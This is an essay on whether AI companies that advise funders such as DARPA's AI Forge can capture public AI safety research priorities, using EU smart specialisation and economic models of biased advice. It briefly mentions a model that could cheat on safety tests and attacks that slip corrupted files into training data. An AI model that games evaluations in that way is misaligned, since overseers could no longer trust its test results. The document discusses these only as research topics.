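# Capture risks when industry helps set public priorities for AI safety research

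## What public funders ask of industry, and what smart specialisation is

Governments that fund AI safety research often ask AI companies what it should cover. In January 2026 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held a workshop for a new programme called AI Forge. Eight "frontier" AI companies, which build the most capable models, met chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, along with other officials. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's guide for university researchers, the group reached consensus on a set of research challenges. DARPA published a list of fifteen challenges in June. Universities will do the research, and each may submit one proposal per cycle, on one listed challenge, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's public site.

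The companies at that workshop know more about the technology than almost anyone else, but they also sell it, so a public funder has to decide how much weight to give their advice.

### AI safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they do not. This is difficult partly because developers train a model on enormous amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so even they cannot tell from its code why it gave a certain answer or how it will act in a new situation.

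AI Forge covers three fields of this research. Interpretability is the science of making an AI system's behaviour and decisions understandable to humans. DARPA uses "control" to mean techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent. One listed challenge is designing sealed-off environments that limit what AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, can reach. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone deliberately attacks it, for instance by slipping corrupted files into its training data. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes alignment, a related term, as making sure that models "operate as they should do" even as their abilities change quickly. Wider definitions of safety research also include the misuse of AI by criminals and society's capacity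 to cope when systems fail, so any funder's list of topics leaves a good deal out.

Companies do much of this research themselves because customers do not want a product that misbehaves. DARPA argues for public money on the grounds that the problems on its list "lack immediate commercial payoff" and that industry therefore underfunds them. Economists would say more generally that a company that finds a better way to detect hidden flaws in a model pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with rivals, customers and bystanders, so it will do less of this work than the public would want. Companies also have a reason to avoid some research, such as a study that might show their own product to be less safe than buyers believe.

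Public money is meant for topics that companies neglect, yet the funder asks those same companies to name the topics. There is good reason to ask them, because a company knows better than any outsider what it has left undone and why. But it may also name work that it would have paid for anyway. Public money spent on that work has little *additionality*, the part of a result that would not have happened without the funding.

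Officials still ask industry because they have few alternatives. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that much of the critical expertise is now in universities, startups and leading AI companies rather than in traditional government laboratories. DARPA developed AI Forge with the National Science Foundation, a large US funder of university research, and worked closely with a small Commerce Department office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. (The office has since changed its name, and appears in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) These bodies have plenty of scientists, but none of the three builds frontier models.

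### Four things a consultation can supply

A consultation is any organised way of asking outsiders what to fund. It can be an invited workshop, a standing advisory board, a consortium or an open call, like the notice in the Federal Register (2025) that invited "all interested parties" to comment on how to rewrite the US national plan for AI research. A consultation can give the funder four things, each with a different risk: facts about the technology, nominations of topics, a ranking of those topics, and resources such as computing power or access to models.

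Companies have more facts to offer than anything else. A company can tell officials what its newest models do, which safety techniques failed on larger systems and how often a fault turns up in real use. Officials can check some of this by running their own tests or asking a competitor. Making false claims is therefore risky for the company, and omission is the more likely problem. A company could make ten true statements about the weaknesses of current testing methods and withhold an eleventh about its own product, and nobody outside the company could tell.

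Letting companies nominate research topics carries little risk if others nominate topics too. Each company nomination adds an option to the funder's long list without removing any, so a self-serving suggestion only takes up the time officials spend assessing it. But if only AI companies make nominations, officials never assess the problems that those companies have no occasion to see or would prefer not to look into.

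Ranking topics is different, because the budget is finite and moving one topic up moves another down. The order also depends on values as much as on facts, since someone has to weigh a rare catastrophe against a common nuisance, or the needs of a military operator against those of a consumer. Technical knowledge gives a company no special authority on such questions, and its commercial interests bear directly on the answers. Consensus is a crude way to rank topics because it only sorts them into those on the list and those off it. It also lets any participant keep a topic off the list by withholding agreement, even if no one does so at a given meeting.

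Companies that supply resources for research can influence it without advising the funder. University laboratories cannot afford to train frontier models, so AI Forge promises them access to computing power and models on that scale. In Britain, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a public grant programme run by the country's AI Security Institute (AISI), which puts total support at £27 million. If a company in such an arrangement lent its model for some experiments and refused it for others, researchers who needed the model would design experiments that the company permitted. The funder's official priorities would stay the same, and the minutes of the consultation would show no trace of the company's influence.

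Industry can offer a funder facts, nominations and rankings, and the funder can accept one and decline another. In practice, they tend to arrive together. A workshop that produces an agreed list mixes all three, and an outsider reading the list cannot tell which participant supplied which part. This makes influence hard to study, in AI and elsewhere.

### Incumbents, capture and lock-in

An *incumbent* is a firm, university or institute that is already well placed in a field and has something to lose if priorities change. For example, a university department with twenty people trained in one method is an incumbent when a funder considers paying for a different method.

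*Capture* happens when an interested group's influence shifts a public decision away from the public interest and towards the group's own. To show a shift, one has to know or estimate the *counterfactual*, which is what the funder would have chosen without that influence. One then has to show that the influence caused the change and that the new choice serves the public less well. That last step requires some view of the public interest that does not come from the group. Capture does not require bribery or bad faith. An official who hears from the same few companies every month can come to share their sense of what is important while everyone involved behaves properly.

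From outside, capture is easy to confuse with honest error. Engineers recommend problems they understand, and a company's engineers may sincerely overrate the kind of failure they meet at work. That isn't capture if the mistake has nothing to do with the company's interests. Better evidence should correct an honest error, but a captured decision may stand despite any amount of evidence, so the funder may have to change who decides.

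Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision, whereas capture is an outcome. A company can lobby hard and fail, or it can persuade an official of something true, and neither is capture. Counting meetings or submitted comments measures access, which is worth knowing about, but it doesn't show whether the decision changed.

A firm can be right about something that also benefits it. On the *AI Forge* web page, DARPA pitches the programme to frontier companies as a way to "expand national security credibility" and "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of systems, meaning the tools and standards used to check whether an AI system works as it should. A company that helps design a test gains from doing so, but it may also be the best judge of which tests a clever model could cheat on, so the gain alone doesn't prove capture. Evidence of capture would be a gap between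 the test the company favoured and the test that equally knowledgeable people with no product to sell would have favoured. A funder can only look for that gap if it has consulted some of those people.

*Lock-in* occurs when early choices make later change difficult, so priorities persist after the reasons for them have gone. Grants train students in a method, the students become the reviewers of the next grants, and a benchmark that hundreds of papers use is hard to abandon. This can happen without capture, since a list that was sensible when officials wrote it can lock in as firmly as a bad one. But lock-in makes capture more harmful, because the damage from one skewed decision lasts for years. Some funders guard against lock-in with fixed revision dates, though how much these help depends on who does the revising. In *AI Forge* (2026), its June announcement of the challenges, DARPA promised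 to revisit them every six months. The second list, on GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges in four fields.

### Smart specialisation

Programmes like AI Forge are too new to show whether industry's advice was good. The largest body of evidence on priorities that governments chose together with interested parties comes from European regional policy. *Smart specialisation*, or S3 in EU documents, is the EU policy that makes certain regional innovation funding conditional on a strategy with a limited set of priorities.

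Smart specialisation came from Knowledge for Growth, a group of economists that the European Commission's research department assembled to work out how Europe might close its innovation gap with the United States. The EU had set itself the aim in 2000 of becoming the world's most competitive knowledge economy. Uyarra, a specialist in innovation policy at the University of Manchester, traces the idea's first appearance to a 2007 policy brief by two of the group's members, Foray and Van Ark. It initially concerned sectors, and other economists then reworked it into an idea about places.

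Regions had already written innovation strategies under EU schemes that began in the 1990s, but Uyarra argues that they tended to copy one another and chase fashionable technologies that did not suit them. Under smart specialisation, a region was supposed to pick a few fields that built on what it already had. Uyarra points out that the name is a little misleading, because the aim was to use existing strengths to find new opportunities, not to narrow the region's economy. Researchers use *relatedness* to mean how far an activity draws on capabilities a region already has.

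According to the European Court of Auditors' review *Smart specialisation strategies in the EU*, the Commission announced in 2010 that it would build smart specialisation into regional funding, and the regulation followed in 2013. For the 2014–2020 budget period, national or regional authorities needed a strategy before they could draw research and innovation money from the European Regional Development Fund. The strategy had to use an analysis of strengths and weaknesses to concentrate resources on a limited set of priorities. It also had to include measures to encourage private research spending and a system for monitoring progress. The European Parliament's research service noted in 2016 that nobody had tried the policy out first.

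The Commission's 2012 guidance told regions to find their priorities through an *entrepreneurial discovery process*, in which firms, researchers, officials and others identify them together. The reasoning resembles DARPA's. Useful knowledge is scattered, and a regional ministry holds only a little of it. A researcher may know what is technically feasible, while an exporting firm knows what buyers abroad will pay for. The regional government is meant to run the discussion, analyse the results and write the conclusions into the strategy. Extremadura, in western Spain, involved 600 participants in making its first strategy, which had five priority areas.

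This process was only guidance during the first period, though 77% of the 185 strategies used it. EU lawmakers made it mandatory for 2021–2027. Functioning cooperation with stakeholders is now one of seven criteria a strategy must meet, and officials check compliance throughout the period instead of once at the start. Fonseca and Maguire (2024), in *The Good, the Smart, and the Innovative*, describe the change as a move towards continuous engagement. The European Court of Auditors counts more than 170 strategies under the new rules.

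The Commission and the member states check that a strategy meets the legal requirements, but nobody at EU level assesses whether the region picked suitable fields. A region that let its best-connected firms write its list of fields could therefore pass if the paperwork and the process were in order.

The strategies guide €73.8 billion over the two periods, €37.3 billion in the first and €36.5 billion in the second, according to Commission figures that the auditors reproduce. Regional or national authorities, not stakeholders, distribute this money by selecting projects that fit the priorities. The fund has supplied almost half of all national spending on research and innovation in Latvia, but well under 1% in Germany.

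Smart specialisation can help show what happens when interested parties help to set public priorities, because well over a hundred regions, rich and poor, involved them in the same years under common rules. The regions also wrote their choices down, so researchers can compare the documents with data on what each region was good at beforehand and what happened afterwards. The policy is not an experiment in the strict sense, although Uyarra quotes a description of it as probably the "largest innovation policy experiment in the world". It covers every region, so there is no untouched group for comparison, and no one assigned consultations to regions at random.

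The comparison with AI safety is also loose because the funders' aims differ. A region pays for innovation largely so that its firms will grow, so a firm's gain is part of the public aim. A funder of safety research wants, among other things, to find out whether the firms' products are dangerous, and on that point a firm's interest can conflict with the public's. Good results from the regions would therefore carry over to AI safety less readily than bad ones. If incumbents steer priorities poorly even where their own success is the goal, a funder of AI safety research has more reason to worry.

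## Theory: why firms' advice is valuable and how it can mislead

### What firms know and officials do not

The case for asking firms is older than smart specialisation. In the 1940s the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning. He said that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and that it is spread among many people, most of whom could not write their part down for a ministry. Hayek wanted planners to leave decisions to the market. Later economists accepted his premise but concluded that a government that intends to set priorities anyway should consult firms.

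In *Economic Development as Self-Discovery* (2003), development economists Ricardo Hausmann and Dani Rodrik gave a reason for government to help discover what a country's firms can make at a profit. Nobody in a poor country knows this in advance, and the only way to find out is for someone to try. An entrepreneur who tries bears the whole loss if the venture fails, but if it succeeds, imitators who did not take the same risk soon compete away the profit. So fewer people try than would be good for the country, and public support for pioneers can help. In *Self-discovery enabling entrepreneurial discovery processes*, Virkkala and Mariussen (2018) trace how this idea led to smart specialisation. Rodrik held that firms' own knowledge is incomplete too, especially about new technologies and markets, so he wanted officials and firms to explore together, with clear criteria for failure and an end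 date for support.

Dominique Foray, one of the economists who devised smart specialisation, built the regional version. In *From smart specialisation to smart specialisation policy*, Foray (2014) says firms hold entrepreneurial knowledge, which combines science and engineering with a sense of who will buy, who else is competing and what supplies a new business would need. He argues that government has no "innate wisdom" about which activities to back, so the information has to come from people who have tried things, and officials should assess it in constant contact with industry.

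Foray's first example is the French town of Morez. In 1796 a nail-maker there, Pierre Hyacinte Caseaux, found he could make spectacles with the same techniques. Other nail-makers copied him, factories followed within twenty years, and Morez became a world centre for glasses. From the 1960s, about a dozen silk firms in Lyon moved into technical fabrics, and their products were used in the nose of Concorde.

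Both stories support the claim that firms spot opportunities that officials would miss. They are weaker support for a policy, because neither involved one. Foray acknowledges this, and argues that government is needed where such discoveries are too rare or where a new activity stalls before it reaches a workable size. He also calls these successes improbable and hard to predict. Readers should therefore be careful with them, since historians study Morez because it succeeded, while a town where someone tried to move from nails to another product and went bankrupt does not get into the literature.

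Hausmann and Rodrik's entrepreneur does not know the answer until she has tried. But an AI company that has watched a safety technique fail on a large model already has the result, so the funder's problem is to get the company to disclose it.

Officials who get close enough to industry to hear such things risk losing their independence. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans compared how Brazil, India and South Korea built up their computer industries. He argued that a government agency needs dense ties with firms to know enough to be useful. It also needs a civil service that recruits on merit, offers long careers and has a purpose of its own, he said, because officials who have ties but no independence become servants of the firms.

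The European Commission's 2012 guidance on smart specialisation similarly asked for governance that could "prevent capture by specific interest groups, powerful lobbies, or major regional stakeholders". Morgan (2017) quotes this with some doubt in *Nurturing novelty*. Such a structure would have to pick people for their competence rather than their rank, and Morgan thinks this contradicts everything known about how regional elites use power and patronage. He also thinks the poorest regions may find the exercise too demanding. If he is right, the governments that most need outside advice are also the least able to resist it.

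### How influence turns into capture

The standard economic explanation of capture comes from George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as something that politicians supply and industries demand. Industries usually win because each firm has a lot at stake and each member of the public has very little. Suppose a public programme costs £60 million and saves eight companies £5 million each, with no benefit to anyone else. The country is £20 million worse off. But each company has £5 million to gain from lobbying for the programme, while each of 30 million taxpayers loses £2 and will probably never hear of it.

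Stigler also listed what industries want from the state, including cash, control over who may enter the market, and public support for *complements*, the things that make a product more valuable. Stigler noted, for example, that airlines back subsidies for airports. Support for complements is the most relevant of the three to research. Research that makes AI systems more dependable is a complement to those systems, so one would expect AI companies to favour public spending on it whether or not it is the best use of the money.

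Stigler's account made capture look normal in government, and many people since have inferred it merely because an industry benefited from a rule. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss objected to this in their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), where they distinguish two degrees of capture. Under *strong* capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new set of rules. Under *weak* capture, the industry's influence has made the regulation worse, but the public still benefits from it. The remedy therefore depends on the degree of capture, and a weakly captured programme should not be abolished.

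They also set a high standard of proof for capture. An accuser has to show both that the industry's influence moved policy away from the public interest and that the industry meant it to. Requiring intent excludes cases where officials have innocently come to share the industry's outlook, which James Kwak, in a chapter of the same book, calls cultural capture. Cultural capture is harder to prove because there may be no letter or meeting to cite as evidence.

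All of this is more difficult in research funding. Engineers can estimate how much damage a heavier lorry does to a road, so critics can check a weight limit against that estimate. Nobody can predict the value of a research topic with similar confidence.

Firms' advice also has to be compared with what real officials would choose, and officials have incentives of their own. McCann, Goddard and colleagues (2014) point out in *Entrepreneurial Search Dynamics* that a sensible but dull priority brings a politician little short-term reward even if it works, so politicians are drawn to eye-catching ones. A list of priorities that firms have skewed towards their own interests could still be better than what a minister would have chosen alone.

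Some economists would avoid the problem by not choosing priorities. Foray quotes Anne Krueger, a former chief economist of the World Bank, who called it "a highly questionable strategy" to pour investment into selected areas and neglect the rest of the economy. These economists prefer measures open to everyone, such as better training. Foray, following Rodrik, answers that hardly any measure is neutral, because almost all of them help some activities more than others. This seems right for research, since a funder that publishes an open call with no priorities still has to pick reviewers, who will have priorities of their own.

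### Advice from an expert with a stake

Suppose now that a firm wants somewhat more money for a topic than is justified, but isn't trying to capture the funder. If the funder knows this, how much can it learn from the firm?

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this situation. An expert knows a fact that the decision-maker does not. The expert sends a message, and the decision-maker then acts. Economists call the message *cheap talk* because sending it takes no money or effort and nobody can check it.

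In the simplest version, the fact is a number *x* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Here *x* is the grant that a research topic deserves, with 1 standing for £10 million. The funder wants to give exactly *x*, while the firm wants the topic to get *x* + *b*, where *b* is the firm's bias. If the funder gives *y*, its loss is (*y* − *x*)² and the firm's loss is (*y* − *x* − *b*)², so for both a big miss is much worse than a small one.

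Precise advice quickly breaks down. Suppose the firm's bias is 0.1, or £1 million, and the funder believes whatever figure the firm gives. If the firm knows the topic deserves 0.4, it will say 0.5. Once the funder learns to subtract 0.1, the firm will say 0.6, and before long the funder can learn nothing from the figures.

Rough advice can still be honest. Suppose the firm can say only "low", for anything under 0.3, or "high", for anything above. The funder then gives the average of the range it hears, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A firm that knows *x* is 0.2 would like the topic to get 0.3. It tells the truth because 0.15 is only 0.15 less than it wants, while lying would get the topic 0.35 more than it wants. The split falls at 0.3 because a firm with exactly that value wants 0.4, halfway between the two grants, and so doesn't care which message it sends.

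The same reasoning covers any number of messages. For the firm to be indifferent at every boundary, each range has to be 4*b* wider than the one below it. The ranges must together span 0 to 1, so *N* of them fit only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With a bias of 0.1, at most two ranges fit, because the expression equals 0.4 for two and 1.2 for three. With a bias of 0.02, up to five fit. With a bias of 0.25 or more, only one range fits, so the funder learns nothing.

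| Firm's bias | Messages | Where the ranges split | Funder's average loss after advice | Funder's average loss if the firm decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.0065 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 1 | no split | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

A funder with no advice would give every topic 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average. One-word advice from a firm with a bias of 0.1 removes nearly two thirds of that loss. These are the best results possible at each level of bias. The model also always allows a worse result, in which the firm's advice carries no information and the funder ignores it.

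When a firm's interests diverge from the funder's, its advice is vague because the funder would not believe anything more exact. The firm loses too, because it would often like to share the true figure but cannot make it credible.

The firm's advice is also vaguer at the high end of the scale. With a bias of 0.1, "low" covers less than a third of the scale and "high" covers the rest. With a bias of 0.02, the lowest of the five ranges is 0.04 wide and the highest is 0.36 wide. A funder therefore learns more when a firm plays down a topic it would profit from than when the firm is enthusiastic about it.

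The last column of the table comes from a different arrangement, in which the funder lets the firm set the grant. The firm then gives every topic *b* too much, so the funder loses *b*². Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares the two arrangements. In this version of the model, handing over the decision beats asking for advice whenever the advice would convey any information. This result is the best theoretical argument for deferring to industry, but it depends on the bias actually being small. If the funder hands over the decision believing that the bias is 0.1 and it is actually 0.5, the average loss is 0.25, three times what the funder would have lost by deciding without consulting the firm.

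Unlike the funder in the model, a real funder can ask several advisers. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied two experts who speak in turn. They found that consulting both is no better than consulting only the less biased one if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Advice from eight AI companies at a workshop may therefore be worth little more than advice from one when the whole industry wants the same answer. It should be worth much more on questions that divide the companies, such as whether a rival's testing method works.

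Another difference is that officials can check some claims. Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, distinguishes cheap talk from an older line of theory in which an expert can withhold information but cannot lie. A suspicious listener can learn a lot under those conditions. Suppose companies can prove their scores on a safety test. The company with the best score publishes it. The next best then has to publish too, or people will assume its score is worse than it is, and this continues until only the worst stays silent. But this works only if the listener knows that the company ran the test, so it does not help with internal experiments that outsiders don't know about.

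The model covers a single meeting, whereas companies return every year, and officials will trust a company less if they catch it exaggerating. However, concern for reputation can also distort advice, because an adviser who wants above all to look well informed has a reason to stay close to what the listener already expects and to withhold a surprising but correct finding.

Finally, a funder usually asks about many topics at once. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) asked whether heavily biased experts, such as paid lobbyists, can give useful advice. On a single question, they cannot if their urge to exaggerate is too strong. But their comparisons between questions can still be credible, because an expert who ranks one topic higher must rank another lower. An industry that wants more money for every topic cannot persuade anyone that one of them deserves £8 million, but it may be believed when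 it says that one topic matters more than another. A ranking might therefore be the most trustworthy advice a biased adviser can offer, provided that the adviser cares about total funding and not about which topics receive it.

That proviso will often fail. A company that sells one kind of product has favourites.

### When an honest ranking misdirects money

Even an honest ranking can misdirect public money if it uses the wrong criterion. Suppose two research topics cost the same, and public funding guarantees that the work gets done. Topic A has a social value of 10 and an 80 per cent chance of being done by companies anyway. Topic B has a social value of 6 and only a 10 per cent chance of being done without public money.

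If a funder asks which topic is more important, the truthful answer is A. But companies would probably work on A anyway, so funding it adds an expected value of only 10 × 0.2 = 2, while funding B adds 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A funder that follows the ranking gives up 3.4, more than half of what it could have achieved, even though nobody has lied or lobbied. A would be the better choice only if the chance of companies doing it anyway were below 46 per cent.

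Industry rankings are likely to often favor research that companies would fund anyway. A company tends to think a topic is important when it keeps running into it, and it has the most reason to pay for research on those topics itself. The better its ranking reflects its own experience, the more the top of the list will consist of work it already plans to do.

The company also knows better than anyone else how likely it is to do a piece of research without public funding. If it would like the public to pay for A, it can say that the chance is 30 per cent, so that A appears to add 7 and ranks first. Officials can hardly check this figure, because they cannot observe what the company would have done without the funding.

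The calculation leaves out some factors, and not all of them count against A. A company that no longer has to pay for A might spend the money on other useful research. If that research were worth 3, funding A would add 2 plus 80 per cent of 3, or 4.4, which is still less than B would add.

Secrecy is a more serious objection, particularly for AI safety. Companies may do research and publish none of it, or only the flattering part. Suppose A is worth 10 to society if it is public but only 5 if it is private, because outsiders cannot use or check private work. Without public money, society can expect 80 per cent of 5, which is 4, so funding A adds 6, more than funding B would. A funder would therefore need to ask what companies would publish as well as what research they would do, and a topic that every company already works on could still deserve public money.

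### Why early priorities persist

The discussion so far concerns a single decision, but the priorities set in one round also shape the next. W. Brian Arthur explained how in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, a property he called increasing returns.

A field can end up with the worse of two research methods even when each laboratory chooses sensibly. Suppose method A is worth 10 to the first laboratory that uses it, and 1 more for each laboratory that already does, because there are colleagues to learn from and software to borrow. Method B starts at 8 but gains 3 with each user. The first laboratory picks A, since 10 is more than 8. The second compares 11 with 8 and also picks A, and every later one has still more reason to. After ten laboratories have chosen A, it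 is worth 20 to the next. If those ten had chosen B, it would be worth 38. In Arthur's fuller model, adopters have different tastes and arrive in random order, so an early accident can permanently determine which method the field uses.

A public grant at the start is an early push of this kind. If the funder later asks the field what to support, most of the people it asks will be users of A, who can truthfully say that A is worth more to them today.

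Gernot Grabher's *The Weakness of Strong Ties* (1993) identifies three kinds of regional lock-in in the Ruhr, Germany's old coal and steel district. *Functional* lock-in came from decades of close dealing between steelmakers and their suppliers. The suppliers knew what their big customers wanted, so they neglected their own research and marketing and had no alternatives when orders fell. *Cognitive* lock-in was a shared outlook that led people to mistake a permanent decline for another temporary downturn. *Political* lock-in came from an alliance of companies, unions and governments that delayed the region's reorganisation by continuing to support coal and steel. Evans recommends dense ties of this sort, but the Ruhr shows how they can go wrong when everyone involved depends on the same industry.

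Lock-in need not be permanent. Koschatzky and Hansmeier (2026), in *Structural and transformative change*, link it to the decline of once highly successful regions, but add that a region's particular assets can also provide the basis for renewal. Morgan gives a mixed account of the Basque Country in northern Spain. A small group of politicians and officials with similar ideas ran innovation policy there for decades, and the region had invested so much in technology centres that it could hardly abandon them. From 2001 the government nevertheless added new centres for basic science while keeping the old ones open. The old centres then sought scientific work of their own, which threatened to duplicate the work of the new ones.

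Virkkala and Mariussen expect an organised consultation to ease this problem. They distinguish *exploitation*, which refines what people already know, from *exploration*, which looks for something new. Each crowds out the other, and strong industrial clusters lean towards exploitation. They think the entrepreneurial discovery process can push a region towards exploration by bringing together people whose knowledge had been separate.

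Hassink and Gong (2019), in *Six critical questions about smart specialization*, are much less hopeful. They call the policy's promise of transformation "delusional" and argue that the discovery process "could very likely lead to lock-ins". They also think that structurally weak regions are less likely to benefit. A discovery process might favour existing strengths because officials can only invite organisations that exist, not those from industries the region might have in fifteen years. The organisations with staff to spare for workshops are also mostly large and well established.

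*In response to ‘Six critical questions about smart spezialisation’* (Foray, 2019) restates the policy's basic principles and reviews what its designers had learned since 2014. Those principles meet part of the criticism. Foray had always said that the policy should support new activities, never a whole existing sector. In one of his invented examples, a group of traditional ceramics firms explores advanced ceramics for new markets. The firms are incumbents, but the money pays for their move into a new activity.

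Foray went further in *Six additional replies*, his response to a later critic, Maximilian Benner. He conceded that practice had changed little and still reflected the Commission's original instructions, while the theory had moved on. He wrote that critics should say whether they are attacking the theory or the way regions carried it out.

Foray's request is fair, but it only partly answers Hassink and Gong, because a public funder pays for the policy as it is carried out, not for the theory. If regions that try to support new activities keep ending up with lists of their present industries, either the instructions were bad or the process tends to produce such lists whatever the instructions are. In the second case, Hassink and Gong would be right.

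Favouring existing strengths can be reasonable. McCann and colleagues cite a good deal of research finding that economies do best when they branch out into activities close to what they already do, so some relatedness is intended. The problem arises when a region only continues its existing activities. In AI safety, there is much less reason to stay close to what companies already do well, because nobody is yet equipped to study some of the dangers.

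### What each mechanism predicts

Several of these mechanisms can produce the same list of priorities. A vague list, for example, could come from biased advisers whom nobody would believe if they were precise. It could also come from sharing out the money, since McCann and colleagues note that every political stakeholder wants some funding for its own constituents, and a broad heading has room for all of them. Telling the explanations apart requires evidence that would fit one but not the others.

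- If dispersed knowledge is what counts, priorities that officials set together with firms and researchers should do better than priorities they set alone, above all where the officials know little about the field.
- If advisers shade what they say, their advice should get vaguer as their interests move away from the funder's, and sharper where someone can check it. If the participants are only sharing out money, priorities should get broader or more numerous as more of them take part.
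- Capture should tilt the list towards topics that pay the participants, compared with a list from equally knowledgeable people who have nothing to sell. The tilt should be smaller where the funder has experts of its own.
- Where additionality is low, the chosen fields should do well, and so should similar fields that got no public money.
- Under lock-in, the same priorities and the same participants should turn up at every revision, even after poor results. Priorities with buildings and permanent staff attached should be the last to go.

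## What regions chose, compared with what they were good at

If incumbents steered a region's choice of priorities, its list should favour industries the region already had. Several groups have compared the lists with economic data, mostly using a European Commission database in which staff assigned each region's priorities to standard economic sectors.

### Measuring what a region is good at

The usual measure of a region's strength in a sector is *revealed comparative advantage*, which divides the sector's share of jobs in the region by its share of jobs across Europe. If food manufacturing provides 6 per cent of jobs in a region and 3 per cent in Europe, the region scores 2. Any score above 1 counts as an advantage. The score doesn't measure productivity, so the region would still score 2 if its food factories were unproductive.

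Researchers also infer how close a new sector would be to the old ones from which sectors tend to occur together. Suppose 20 regions specialise in air transport, 80 specialise in restaurants, and 16 do both. Then 80 per cent of the air transport regions also specialise in restaurants, but only 20 per cent of the restaurant regions specialise in air transport. The *proximity* of the two sectors is the lower figure, 0.2, which stops a very common sector from looking close to everything.

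Marrocu, Paci and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Implementation of Smart Specialization Policy*, calculated proximities for 64 European sectors. Researchers take a high proximity as a sign that two sectors need similar skills and suppliers. The closest pair, at 0.74, was rubber and plastics with fabricated metal products, while agriculture and head offices had a proximity of zero. A high proximity doesn't always reflect similar needs. Shops and hotels scored 0.71, perhaps more because both serve tourists than because they share skills.

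*Relatedness density* combines the proximities into one number for each possible target sector *j* in a region:

density of *j* = Σ *I*(*i*) × *φ*(*i*, *j*) ÷ Σ *φ*(*i*, *j*)

Here *φ*(*i*, *j*) is the proximity between sector *i* and the target, and *I*(*i*) is 1 if the region has an advantage in sector *i* and 0 otherwise. Both sums cover every sector except the target.

For example, an economy might have only three sectors besides the target, with proximities to it of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a region specialises in just one of them, its density is that sector's proximity divided by the total of 1, which gives 0.6 for the closest sector, 0.3 for the middle one and 0.1 for the most distant. A simple count would give one out of three each time. Density is higher when the specialism is closer to the target sector, which the region should then find easier to start.

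### How closely the choices matched

Marrocu and colleagues compared these measures with the strategies of 166 regions. They counted a country such as Hungary as one region if it wrote a single national strategy. On average, a region had a comparative advantage in 43 per cent of the sectors it chose. Choosing sectors at random would have given about a third, because the average density of 0.35 across all sectors implies that a typical region has an advantage in roughly that share of them. The correlation between having an advantage in a sector and choosing it averaged only 0.13, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect match.

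In 107 of the 166 regions, there was no statistically significant association between what the region chose and what it was good at. Some of those regions may still have mildly favoured their strengths, because with 64 sectors a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be significant at the usual level. The other 59 regions did show a significant association, and that is many more than chance would produce. Overall, regions seem to have leaned slightly towards what they already did, with large differences between them.

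A weak match with existing specialisms isn't necessarily a failure, since the policy was meant to support new activities. The sectors are also so broad that a new activity can fall within an existing specialism, as advanced ceramics would for Foray's ceramics firms.

Relatedness is therefore a better test. For each region, Marrocu and colleagues ranked all the sectors by density and calculated the highest average density possible for a list as long as the region's own. They define the loss as the percentage by which the region's actual average fell short of that figure. A region that could have averaged 0.40 but averaged 0.35 has a loss of 12.5 per cent. The loss was above 10 per cent in 92 regions, including 19 where it was above 20 per cent, and below 5 per cent in only 17. Mazowieckie, the Polish region around Warsaw, had a loss of 1.6 per cent, while Bulgaria had a loss of 35 per cent.

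These losses are hard to judge without knowing how much regions would have lost by choosing sectors at random. The sectors they chose had an average density of 0.354, against 0.345 for all sectors. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that random lists would have lost about 14 per cent, while the real ones lost about 12. By this measure, the analysis and consultation behind the strategies produced choices only slightly better than random ones.

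This is partly because the lists were long. The average strategy covered 22 of the 82 sectors in the Commission's classification, and Calabria, in southern Italy, covered 48. A list that covers more than half of a region's economy will inevitably resemble that economy. The lists were long partly because some priorities were broadly worded. Some regions named a priority as narrow as surface coating technologies, but one chose "Humans and Technology", which could include nearly anything.

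Regions with better governments chose priorities that more closely matched their strengths. Marrocu and colleagues combined their two tests into one score and compared it with an index of government quality that covers corruption, impartiality and public services. The association held when they allowed for education, research spending, population density and the mix of industries. However, most well-governed regions are also rich, and the statistics cannot cleanly separate the two. The model also explains only about 13 per cent of the variation in how well regions' choices matched their strengths.

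### Why another study found a preference for related industries

*Searching through the Haystack* (Deegan, Broekel and Fitjar, 2021) found more support for relatedness as a factor in regions' choices. It covered 128 regions and 66 industries and estimated what made a region more likely to choose an industry. Each extra unit on its relatedness index raised the odds by 2 to 8 per cent, depending on the model.

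Deegan and colleagues also scored industries by *complexity*, the level of skill their occupations demand. The scale runs from vehicle cleaners to physicists and astronomers. Complex industries are attractive because fewer regions can compete in them, but a region without related skills will probably fail at them. Relatedness should therefore matter most when a region aims for a complex industry. In practice, regions slightly favoured complex industries but gave relatedness no extra weight when choosing them. The researchers think some regions were chasing fashionable industries they had no basis for, while others backed safe ones that might have grown anyway, a possible case of low additionality.

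The two studies disagree less than they appear to, partly because their samples differ. Deegan and colleagues studied only strategies from one tier of regional government, which excluded Germany's states and national strategies such as Bulgaria's. Marrocu and colleagues suggest that the large share of southern European regions in that sample may explain the result. In their own data, southern regions had an average loss of 10.3 per cent, compared with 15.1 per cent for eastern regions.

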